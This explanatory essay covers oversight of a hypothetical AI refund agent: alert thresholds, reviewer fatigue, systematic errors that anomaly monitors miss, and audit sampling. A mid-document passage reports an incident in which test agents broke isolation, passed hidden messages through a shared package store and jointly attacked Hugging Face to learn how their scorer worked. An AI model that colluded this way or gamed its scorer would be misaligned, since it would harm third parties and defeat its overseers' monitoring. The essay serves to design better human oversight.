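| Current threshold | P-values up to 0.70%, raised from a looser limit of 2% twelve days ago |
| Alerts | 97, all reviewed |
| Confirmed errors | 29 |
| Random checks of unflagged decisions this week | 30 read, none wrong |

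The total number of decisions has to come from outside the monitoring system. If the gateway supplied the total, it would leave out the 300 decisions the gateway failed to record, and the summary would wrongly show complete coverage.

The random checks are weaker evidence than they seem, because finding no errors in 30 decisions is consistent with a true error rate of nearly 10%. About 3% of the refund agent's unflagged decisions are wrong, mostly refusals of prepaid cards, and a sample of 30 has a good chance of containing none of them. The summary should therefore include the number of decisions checked as well as the result.

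Without this information, overseers can't tell whether an empty report means that the agent behaved well, the monitor was broken or the threshold was too high. The refund detector flags about 70 acceptable decisions a day, so even a perfect agent would trigger alerts. If its report is empty, the retailer should check the monitor first.

Some alerts are so rare that an empty report is normal. Suppose the retailer also monitors attempts by the agent to use tools outside its permissions, and expects about one alert a month. On roughly 29 days in 30 there will be nothing to report. Each morning, the retailer can send a harmless test attempt through the same system, without the power to change any real account, and compare the result with the day's records:

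| Reason for the empty report | Daily count of tool calls | Test attempt | Highest real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour | Matches the tools' own records | Flagged | Below the original threshold |
| Broken sensor | Too low, or missing | Not recorded | Unknown |
| Threshold too high | Matches the tools' own records | Recorded but not flagged | May be above the original threshold |

The test attempt should score only slightly above the original threshold, because an extreme one would raise an alert even if someone had since set the threshold far too high. The summary should list the test separately so nobody counts it as a real attempt. A successful test shows only that the monitor can detect attempts of that kind.

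### Knight Capital's 97 emails

In its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes a company that received an early warning and did not act on it. Knight, a stockbroker, settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. In late July 2012, Knight was installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of them, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old, defective function called Power Peg.

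On 1 August, between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent 97 automated emails to a group of employees. The emails named the order system and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When trading began, the old function kept sending orders without detecting that Knight had already filled them. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

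Senior staff noticed large holdings building up in one account as the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but their monitoring screen did not display limits, so they had to know the figure already. The screen produced no automatic alerts, and heavy trading delayed its data. Because the account combined holdings from several sources, the staff could not quickly tell where the large holdings had come from.

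Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the system kept sending orders. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses with a procedure for including the emails in its monitoring. The SEC made this judgement in hindsight, and its order gives no count of the harmless messages that the same employees received. Still, the case shows why an alert needs a named recipient, a visible limit and an agreed response. A retailer that sent its refund alerts to a shared mailbox could easily make the same mistake.

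Knight had also responded too narrowly to an earlier error. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Grouping and priority

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have managed large numbers of alarms for decades. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. By this definition, a rise in the approval rate from 60% to 60.5% should normally go in the trend report instead of raising an alarm, because nobody has to act on it that day.

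The standard suggests an average of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator, with about two as the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood. Knight's 97 emails arrived at an average of nearly 11 every ten minutes, so even someone reading them would have needed a better way to receive them.

If the retailer's 100 alerts arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, there is one about every five minutes. Two reviewers would each receive one about every ten minutes, which matches the standard's target. The comparison is rough because a plant operator also has to run the plant, while a refund reviewer may only read cases. But a reviewer who needs 20 minutes for a difficult fraud case could not keep up even with one alert every ten minutes.

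Grouping alerts that share a cause can reduce the reviewer's load. If a payment-service failure produces 40 double refunds averaging $80, one report can list the number of cases, the $3,200 total and the earliest deadline for cancelling a payment. The reviewer can then ask for a single correction. At Knight, one message with a running count of the same error would have been harder to overlook than 97 separate messages.

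But a group can hide a case that does not belong in it. If one of the 40 is a $2,500 bank transfer, that transfer needs its own alert. Grouping also should not keep new evidence from reaching overseers, since a blanket block on repeat alerts, like U.S. Bank's, can hide later suspicious activity.

Priority should reflect the possible harm and the time left to prevent it. A common guideline in ISA-18.2 is to give about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, so that a high priority still distinguishes the most urgent alarms. About five of the retailer's 100 alerts would be high priority under this guideline. A $2,500 transfer that leaves in 30 minutes should rank above the coffee-machine refund, which someone can reverse until the evening, even if the transfer has a lower anomaly score.

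### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Even an attentive reader may miss an error when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools in images crowded with overlapping, semi-transparent objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. They also decided more quickly that an image contained no tool when tools were rare.

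Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, most of which used target rates of 2% to 5% for the rare condition. It found that when targets were rare, people became more inclined to answer that nothing was there, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval about 1.5 to 2.1). It found no reliable change in their ability to distinguish images with a target from those without.

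The true shift may be smaller than reported. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that weak results were less likely to be published. Caruso and colleagues also had to exclude more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria because of missing data. But professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research that found the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

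People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is rare. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A refund reviewer who sees double payments every day might therefore miss the one case a year in which the agent has changed a digit in an account number.

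These experiments suggest that a precise detector also helps reviewers recognize the errors it flags. Errors make up 30% of the refund alerts, so reviewers see them often. If precision fell to the 3.4% that Snowflake found among its flagged sessions, reviewers might clear cases more readily. If their miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, as in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, and the detector flagged 60% of errors, the retailer would catch 42% of all errors instead of 56%. The exact figures may not transfer, because reading a refund case for several minutes is a different task from looking at an image for seconds.

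Reviewers are more likely to answer "nothing wrong" by habit in random checks, because isolated errors make up only about 0.2% of the unflagged decisions. The reviewer should have to calculate the correct refund and enter the amount before seeing the agent's decision. Having to enter a number makes it harder to answer by habit.

Researchers disagree about how best to reduce the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies tested earlier, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people read each image. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied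 60 people and attributed most misses to lapses of attention. If this explanation also applies to refund reviewers, shorter shifts may help more than a different mix of cases.

Feedback can even make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where participants learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find. A retailer that congratulates its reviewers each time they correctly clear an alert might therefore teach them to expect no errors.

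The retailer can still mix a few known errors into the reviewers' queue to measure how many errors they catch. Airport X-ray machines similarly add images of weapons to scans of passengers' bags. If the reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their estimated recall is 70%, although with so few cases the true figure could plausibly lie between 48% and 85%. The planted cases take up review time, and the software has to prevent decisions on them from moving real money.

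### Confident reviewers and useless checks

A reviewer may also work hard on a case and still check the wrong thing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions.

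The participants found and repaired only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, but participants who knew the programming language better found more defects.

Participants looked for problems beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those they did something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. They examined risks specific to the task in 40 cases and produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in 35. They did not recognise what that evidence meant in five cases and did not complete the repair in four more.

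In one task, which resembles the refund agent's work, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. An ordinary example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Instructing the participants to "review carefully" would not have pointed them to this test. Similarly, a refund alert should show the total paid and the price, with an instruction to compare them.

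The study also suggests that past alarms may not keep reviewers alert for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

Participants improved after seeing their results, resolving 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, but practice may explain some of this. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed. The extra time might have helped them find the defects, or they might have needed it to repair what they found. The retailer should judge its reviewers by the errors they catch in cases with known answers, because their confidence is a poor guide and their speed is hard to interpret.

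### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these practices for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The refund agent probably falls outside this group, but a similar agent that decided who could buy on credit might be included.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The organisation must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

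Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand its limits, monitor its operation, and detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. An alert would therefore be a poor basis for compliance if overseers had no working way to intervene.

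The Act does not limit the number of alerts or set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The requirement to make reviewers aware of automation bias is also modest, since participants in the coding experiment knew the automatic checks were incomplete and still missed most of the silent defects.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices.

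## Why systematic errors pass an exception filter

Suppose the refund detector has passed its tests and the reviewers read every alert. The agent still wrongly refuses 300 prepaid-card customers a day. Even a more accurate detector of the same kind would still leave most of these refusals unread, because of how deviation scores work.

### The argument

Let x be everything the retailer records about a decision, and s(x) its deviation score. The detector calculates s(x) from only x and the baseline, so two decisions with identical records get the same score even if one of them is wrong.

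Now suppose a systematic error is as frequent in the new data as in the baseline and takes the same form, meaning that the records of the wrong decisions have the same distribution in both periods. Then, for any threshold t,

share of these errors with s(x) ≥ t today = share of these errors with s(x) ≥ t in the baseline

The retailer set its threshold so that only 0.70% of ordinary past decisions reach it. If the wrong refusals had the same distribution of scores as the other decisions, 0.70% of them reached the threshold when it was set, and the same share reaches it now.

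To pass the filter, an error has to be common as well as constant. A fault that appears once a month has few similar cases in the baseline, so it may score high every time. Wrong refusals of prepaid cards, by contrast, make up 3% of all decisions, and a 30-day baseline contains 9,000 of them.

Sometimes no method can find the error from the log alone. Suppose two retailers have identical logs, but the refusals were right at only one of them, where the refused prepaid customers had already received their money in a shop. If neither log records shop refunds, any program that reads only the logs must reach the same verdict on both. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the same point about biased labels in medical data, which it calls "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data". A difference between groups of patients may reflect biased diagnoses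 or real differences in health. According to the paper, investigators will likely need domain experts to decide which in almost every case, although comparison with another health outcome can sometimes help.

### Two alerts out of 300

Lowering the threshold adds wrong refusals and other ordinary decisions in the same proportion. This table leaves out the 50 isolated errors and assumes that the wrong refusals score like the rest:

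| False-positive rate | Decisions flagged a day | Wrong refusals among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70% | 70 | 2 |
| 2% | 199 | 6 |
| 10% | 995 | 30 |
| 50% | 4,975 | 150 |

At the current threshold, the detector flags 60% of the isolated errors but only 0.70% of the wrong refusals. The day's 100 alerts contain two wrong refusals, while 100 decisions chosen at random would contain three on average. To see half of the wrong refusals, the reviewers would have to read about half of all decisions.

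The two sessions that do reach a reviewer get there for reasons unrelated to the error. In one, the customer might have written an unusually long message, and in the other, the agent might have checked the policy twice. The alert points the reviewer to the long message or the repeated check. Once the reviewer finds a harmless explanation for it, they may clear the case without asking whether the customer deserved the money.

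Correcting the agent would be more likely to raise an alarm than leaving it alone. If the retailer repaired the fault overnight, 300 more customers a day would get refunds and the approval rate would rise from 60% to 63%. That is about six standard deviations above the baseline and outside the control limits of 58.5% and 61.5%. A detector that takes payment method into account would also flag the newly approved prepaid claims, since the agent used to refuse most of them.

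### How an error comes to look normal

An error can enter the baseline in several ways, and each defeats a different comparison:

| Origin of the error | Example | Comparison that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| People made it first | The agent learned from clerks who refused prepaid cards | With the clerks' decisions |
| The agent has made it since launch | The agent has refused prepaid cards since its first week | With any period of the agent's history |
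| A rolling baseline absorbed it | The agent slowly became too lenient | With recent weeks |
| All the peers make it | All ten copies of the agent refuse prepaid cards | With the other copies |
| Nobody sees the outcome | Refused customers never send back the goods for inspection | With recorded outcomes |

An error may belong in several rows at once, as the prepaid refusals probably do.

Suppose the retailer's clerks had also refused prepaid cards because their old tills could not pay money back to them. An agent trained on the clerks' decisions would learn to refuse the cards without learning why, and would keep refusing them after the retailer replaced the tills. If clerks decided alongside the agent during a trial period, their decisions would then closely match. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes learning from decisions that human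 experts make consistently, but only where there is reason to think the consistency comes from expertise and not, as with these clerks, from a limitation of their equipment.

According to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), automated hiring tools used by Amazon and others learned social biases from past data. The tools' choices then produced more biased data for later training, so the error grew.

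### When most of the peers misbehave

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how a peer comparison could fail. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test in which they had to exploit known weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake.

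Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The counts are approximate because a small fraction of the activity was missing from the data and the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

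The investigators do not report that OpenAI compared the agents with their peers, so what such a comparison would have found is an inference. Suppose a monitor had compared the agents on the message board with each other, recording 1 for each agent that attacked and 0 for each that did not. The average would have been 0.58 and the standard deviation 0.49. Each attacker would have been 0.8 standard deviations above the average, and each of the other agents 1.2 below it. The monitor would have classified the attackers as normal and given the other agents higher deviation scores.

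The result depends on which peers the monitor compares each agent with. If there were 20,000 agents and the monitor had compared them all, the attackers would have made up 3.5% of the group, and each would have been more than five standard deviations above the average. An operator might still have preferred a narrower group, for the same reason that the retailer compares electronics claims with other electronics claims. Agents with impossible tasks shared a motive to cheat, so grouping agents by task difficulty could have put many of the attackers together.

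Peer comparison works best when agents make mistakes independently, but these agents recruited one another. Comparing each agent's actions with its assigned task would have been more useful here, since agents that joined the attack recognised that it was outside their task.

### Past cost as a measure of need

The best-documented case comes from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that helps hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this type assess about 200 million people in the United States each year. This one used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their medical costs in the next. Hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

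The researchers obtained the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and compared them with the patients' later costs and medical records. The score predicted cost with little bias. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995.

The medical records, however, showed that at the 97th percentile of the score, above which the hospital selected patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had more difficulty getting care. The program did not use race as an input, but it learned from spending that reflected this difference. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection in which the last patients admitted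 from each group were equally ill, the Black share of the automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The program was a risk score, not an anomaly detector, but the error was of the same kind. A monitor that compared each year's predictions with actual costs would have missed the error, because costs were a poor measure of need. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with illness, which the program was not designed to predict.

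Human review did little to correct the error. Doctors received information about patients above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9%. The doctors may have had reasons that the data did not show, but their review did not guarantee a correction.

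The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was an experiment on existing data, and the paper does not report its effect on patients' care. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, recommends that those who document health data highlight labels at high risk of bias, including those based on substitute measures, such as cost used to estimate the need for care.

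### Outcomes that nobody sees

Obermeyer and colleagues had medical records for patients whom the program passed over, but often a decision prevents anyone from collecting evidence of whether it was right. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail. The court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant, so the outcomes on record are not a random sample of all cases.

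*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. If an officer had granted a loan that a proposed AI system would have refused, repayment records showed which of them was right, but there were no such records for loans that the officer had refused and the system would have granted.

Refunds can have the same problem. Suppose the retailer asks customers to send back faulty goods only after the agent approves a claim. If the agent refunds a kettle that works, warehouse staff will discover the mistake, but they won't see a broken kettle whose refund was refused, because the customer keeps it. The retailer therefore finds wrong approvals but almost no wrong refusals. If it counts every decision without a known error as correct, nearly all the wrong refusals will enter the baseline as good examples.

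Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, uses differences between decision-makers. Lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter judges would have jailed, so researchers can observe outcomes that would otherwise be unknown. Contraction would not help with the prepaid cards if all ten copies of the agent refused the same customers, because there would be no outcomes to observe for those customers.

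Later work allows more comparisons but does not remove the gap. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for trials in which some human decision-makers, chosen at random, receive advice from an AI system. The trial can show whether the advice improves their decisions, even though the outcomes of refused cases remain unknown. For an AI system that would decide alone, the method gives only a range of possible results. The range widens as the share of cases that the people refused but the system would accept grows.

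Suppose a new version of the refund agent would approve the 300 prepaid claims and decide everything else as before. If the retailer could not find out whether those claims were valid, the new version's error rate might be anywhere from three percentage points lower than the old one's to three points higher. Another month of the same records would not narrow that range.

### A small feedback loop

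Past findings can also determine where reviewers look next. Suppose that 33% of alerts about televisions and 30% of alerts about shoes are real errors. Each week the retailer divides 100 reviews between the two in proportion to the errors found the week before. In the first week it divides them equally, and reviewers find an average of 16.5 errors among the televisions and 15 among the shoes. With those results, televisions get 52 reviews in the second week and shoes get 48.

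Each week the ratio of television reviews to shoe reviews grows by a factor of 33/30, or 1.1. Ignoring chance variation, the loop develops as follows:

| Week | Television reviews | Shoe reviews | Errors found in shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 15 |
| 11 | 72 | 28 | 8 |
| 26 | 92 | 8 | 3 |
| 51 | 99 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

After a year, shoes seem almost free of errors, although their error rate never changed. Under this rule, a group with no recorded errors, such as prepaid refusals, would get no reviews, so its error count would stay at zero.

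Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved a similar result for police patrols. Their model represents each recorded crime as a ball, coloured by area. Every day the police draw a ball to decide which area to patrol, and if they find a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, all the patrols eventually go to the area with the higher rate. With equal rates, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and the initial records, so the police never learn that the rates are equal.

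Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because the police hear of them regardless of where they patrol. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the 10% area 46.4% of the patrols. The correct share is 47.6%, so most of the distortion disappears when the rates are this close. However, the model assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate in both areas. Similarly, customer complaints would give the retailer the same protection only if prepaid customers complained as readily as others.

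The model covers two areas and uses only counts. Ensign and colleagues also show how to correct it by discarding more of the discovered crimes from the areas that police visit most. The retailer could similarly divide the errors found in each group by the number of reviews in that group. Shoes would then show a 30% error rate again, but the retailer still couldn't calculate a rate for a group with no reviews.

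### The normalisation of deviance

Organisations can come to accept errors that their staff have seen. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in a 1996 book about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that she first expected to find misconduct by managers who ignored the rules. She found from the records that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and followed it consistently.

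Engineers knew the rubber seals in the booster rockets had problems. They could inspect the seals only after a flight, so each time they worked out the fault and tried to fix it. The shuttle kept returning, the fixes seemed to work, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Before the last launch, engineers advised against flying below 53°F but lacked enough data to persuade the managers, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F. *Risk in the rules*, in Times Higher Education, quotes Vaughan as writing that engineers and managers had reached a shared understanding that let them carry on "as if nothing was wrong" despite continual evidence to the contrary.

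The retailer's reviewers could do something similar with the two wrong refusals they see each day. Once a reviewer clears the first, it becomes a precedent for clearing the next. After a year, the retailer would have more than 700 wrong refusals on file, each approved by a person. It must add cleared cases to the baseline to stop repeated alerts about legitimate sessions, and these refusals would be added with them. A new reviewer who doubted a refusal would find that colleagues had approved hundreds like it.

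Vaughan's book studies one organisation after a disaster, so it cannot show how often accepted anomalies turn out to be dangerous. But the pattern recurred at NASA in 2003, when foam struck the shuttle Columbia during launch and damaged its wing, and the shuttle broke apart on its return. Vaughan took part in the investigation, which reached findings similar to those about Challenger.

### Replies to the argument

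A supplier could answer that anomaly detection was never meant to find every wrong decision. This is true by definition, and Sharif admits the same about his own format. The answer is adequate when a company uses the detector only to find changes and checks ordinary decisions some other way.

The detector is inadequate when the company uses it to decide which decisions nobody will read. If the refund manager sees 30 confirmed errors in a day and knows that the detector's tested recall is 60%, she will estimate that it missed 20. It actually missed about 320, so its recall across all 350 wrong decisions is about 9%. The 60% figure was correct, but only for isolated errors.

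Written rules and language-model judges can close the gap because their assessment of a decision doesn't depend on whether it is usual. For this to work, the policy must settle the case, and the judge must receive both the session and the necessary facts.

Suppose, however, that the policy only tells the agent to refund "the original means of payment", and many customers who paid with prepaid cards have thrown them away. The agent takes the policy to mean that it should refuse these customers, but the retailer intended to offer them store credit. A judge built on the same model may interpret the policy the same way. Sometimes the rule itself is wrong, and the program follows it correctly. The stock-control program that Ackoff examined followed its reordering rule exactly, and the health program predicted cost, as its makers had specified.

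Even an unreliable judge can help, because systematic errors have a common cause. If the judge flagged only 60 of the 300 wrong refusals, a reviewer would see 60 alerts about prepaid cards in one day and would almost certainly notice the connection.

Because the wrong refusals share a cause, a person who recognises one may uncover the whole group, which gives some hope that large errors will eventually surface. If reviewers recognised 10% of the wrong refusals that reached them, they would identify one about every five days. If they recognised 1%, identifying one would take seven weeks on average, and the agent would wrongly refuse more than 14,000 other requests in that time. If they judged each case by past practice, they might never identify one.

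People find errors sooner when those who bear the loss can see it and report it. Knight Capital's staff noticed their faulty trades within minutes because the company's own holdings were growing. The refund agent's wrong refusals cost the retailer nothing at first. If the refused claims average $80, the retailer keeps $24,000 a day that it owes to customers, which makes its accounts look better.

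Some of those customers will complain, but so will customers whose claims the agent correctly refused. If 5% of all refused customers complain, the retailer receives 200 complaints a day, and only 15 come from people the agent wrongly refused for using a prepaid card. A clerk who investigated those 15 properly could discover the fault within a day. If the retailer passes complaints back to the same agent, the agent will probably refuse them again for the same reason.

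## Auditing decisions that raised no alert

The retailer's detector classifies the 300 wrong refusals as normal, so somebody has to check whether decisions that raised no alert were right. The cheapest way is to shift some of the reviewers' time from alerts to these checks.

### Random samples

Suppose the reviewers read 80 alerts and 20 randomly chosen unflagged decisions a day. If the 20 alerts they no longer read are typical, they miss six isolated errors, which costs the retailer about $1,080 a day in preventable losses. The 20 random cases contain fewer than one error on average. The exchange still makes sense because finding one wrong refusal of a prepaid card can lead reviewers to hundreds of bad decisions, while an isolated error affects only one.

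A computer should draw the cases at random, since reviewers would pick the ones that look interesting. It should draw them from the payment and order systems' list of decisions, so that the sample can include decisions the gateway failed to record.

The reviewer judges each case against the returns policy and, where possible, against what happened afterwards. The agent's usual decisions in such cases are not evidence that a decision is right or wrong. If the policy does not settle the case, the reviewer should record that and send the question to whoever owns the policy. Otherwise, the reviewer will fall back on the agent's usual practice and approve the error that the audit should find.

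If an error affects a share p of decisions, the chance that n random cases include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Wrong refusals make up 3% of the agent's decisions, so the retailer needs to check at least 99 cases for a 95% chance of seeing one. At 20 cases a day, that takes five days, during which the agent wrongly refuses another 1,500 customers.

### Sampling by payment type

The retailer can shorten the search by dividing the decisions into groups and sampling from each group, which statisticians call stratified sampling. If it accepts five means of payment, it can review four cases of each. The agent wrongly refuses 60% of prepaid requests, so the chance that four prepaid cases contain no wrong refusal is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. With the same 20 reviews, the reviewers would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one wrong refusal on the first day.

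This works because payment type happens to be the condition behind the error. If the retailer divided the cases by product instead, and prepaid customers bought the same goods as everyone else, each group would have a 3% error rate and the division would not help find the error. Since nobody knows the condition in advance, the retailer can divide the cases differently each week, first by payment type, then by product, reason for the return, and customer's language.

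### The rule of three

If reviewers read 300 random cases and find no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. At an error rate of p, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper 95% limit on the error rate is the p that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the limit is about 3/300, or 1%. In general, the upper 95% limit after n cases without an error is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

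For the refund agent, an error rate of 1% means 100 wrong decisions a day. Reviewers who read 20 cases a day need 15 days to establish even that upper limit. To lower it to 0.1%, they would need 3,000 cases, or 150 days. Random sampling therefore works well for finding common errors, but it is a poor way to rule out rare ones. The rule also assumes that the reviewers recognise every error they read.

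### Recording errors so that they form groups

A reviewer who sees one wrong refusal may correct it and move on. To recognise a pattern, the retailer has to be able to group the cases, so reviewers should record each error in fixed fields with standard values rather than in a free-text comment:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent's decision | Refuse |
| Correct decision | Refund $64 |
| Rule that settles it | Faulty goods, 30 days to claim |
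| First wrong step | The refusal, after a correct policy check |
| Agent's stated reason | "Prepaid cards do not qualify" |
| Facts of the case | Prepaid card, kettle, faulty, day 12, claim in English |
| Versions | Model, prompt and policy |

The facts should cover the whole case, including details that seem irrelevant, because the reviewer does not yet know which details matter. A program can then compare the errors with the other cases in the sample. Suppose a simple random sample of 100 cases contains three errors, all on prepaid cards, which account for 5% of requests. If payment type had nothing to do with the errors, the chance that all three would involve prepaid cards is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Even if the program checked 40 groups of that size, the chance of finding such a match by accident would be at most one in 200, so three errors are enough to justify reading a few dozen more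 prepaid cases.

### Estimating the errors that nobody saw

To estimate a total from a stratified sample, the retailer has to weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the reviewers read one prepaid decision in 124, each error they find among those decisions counts as about 124 errors.

Take five days in which the reviewers read every alert, and assume that 15 of the 400 alerts concerned prepaid cards:

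| Group | Decisions | Read | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 400 | 400 | 1 | 128 | 128 |
| Unflagged, prepaid card | 2,485 | 20 | 124 | 12 | 1,491 |
| Unflagged, other payment | 47,115 | 80 | 589 | 0 | 0 |

The alerts contained 128 errors, of which 120 were isolated and eight were wrong refusals. Reviewers recognise the refusals as errors only if they judge alerts by the policy too. The retailer missed an estimated 1,491 errors, nearly 300 a day, and found about 8% of the total. Without the weights, it would have found 12 errors in 100 unflagged cases, applied that 12% rate to all 49,600 and estimated that it had missed nearly 6,000.

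The estimate is still rough. Twelve errors in 20 cases are consistent with an error rate of 36% to 81% on prepaid cards, or about 180 to 400 errors a day. The other payments may also contain errors, despite the zero in the last row. By the rule of three, 80 cases without an error are consistent with up to about 350 errors a day among those payments. They actually contain 26, the isolated errors that the detector missed. Finding one of these in the sample would have added 589 to the estimate.

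*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* illustrates the same trade-off with work that is 95% routine, 3% borderline and 2% defective. A sample of 100 in those proportions contains only two defects, so missing one lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A sample with 40 cases of each kind measures detection much better, but its results need reweighting to reflect the actual proportions.

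Weighting works only if every decision had some chance of being selected for review. If reviewers read only alerts, unflagged refusals have no chance of selection, and weighting cannot correct for their absence from the sample.

### Tracing outcomes

Checking a decision against the policy cannot show whether a kettle was really broken. The warehouse can inspect goods returned after an approval, but the retailer has to ask for the goods behind a refusal. It could pick ten refusals at random each day, approve them and have the goods sent in. At an average refund of $80, this would cost at most $800 a day, and less because the retailer owes some of that money anyway. It would probably leave out suspected fraud and very large claims, and so learn nothing about them.

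Banks do something similar with their statistical models. The current US guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three banking regulators issued jointly on 17 April 2026. It replaced the 2011 letter SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another of the three regulators, announced it in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and rescinded earlier guidance of its own.

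The guidance describes "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. If errors persist beyond the bank's limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" by experts who have the independence to criticise a model and the standing to get it changed. The refund team could use both ideas, but an auditor who reports to the manager of the review queue has little independence.

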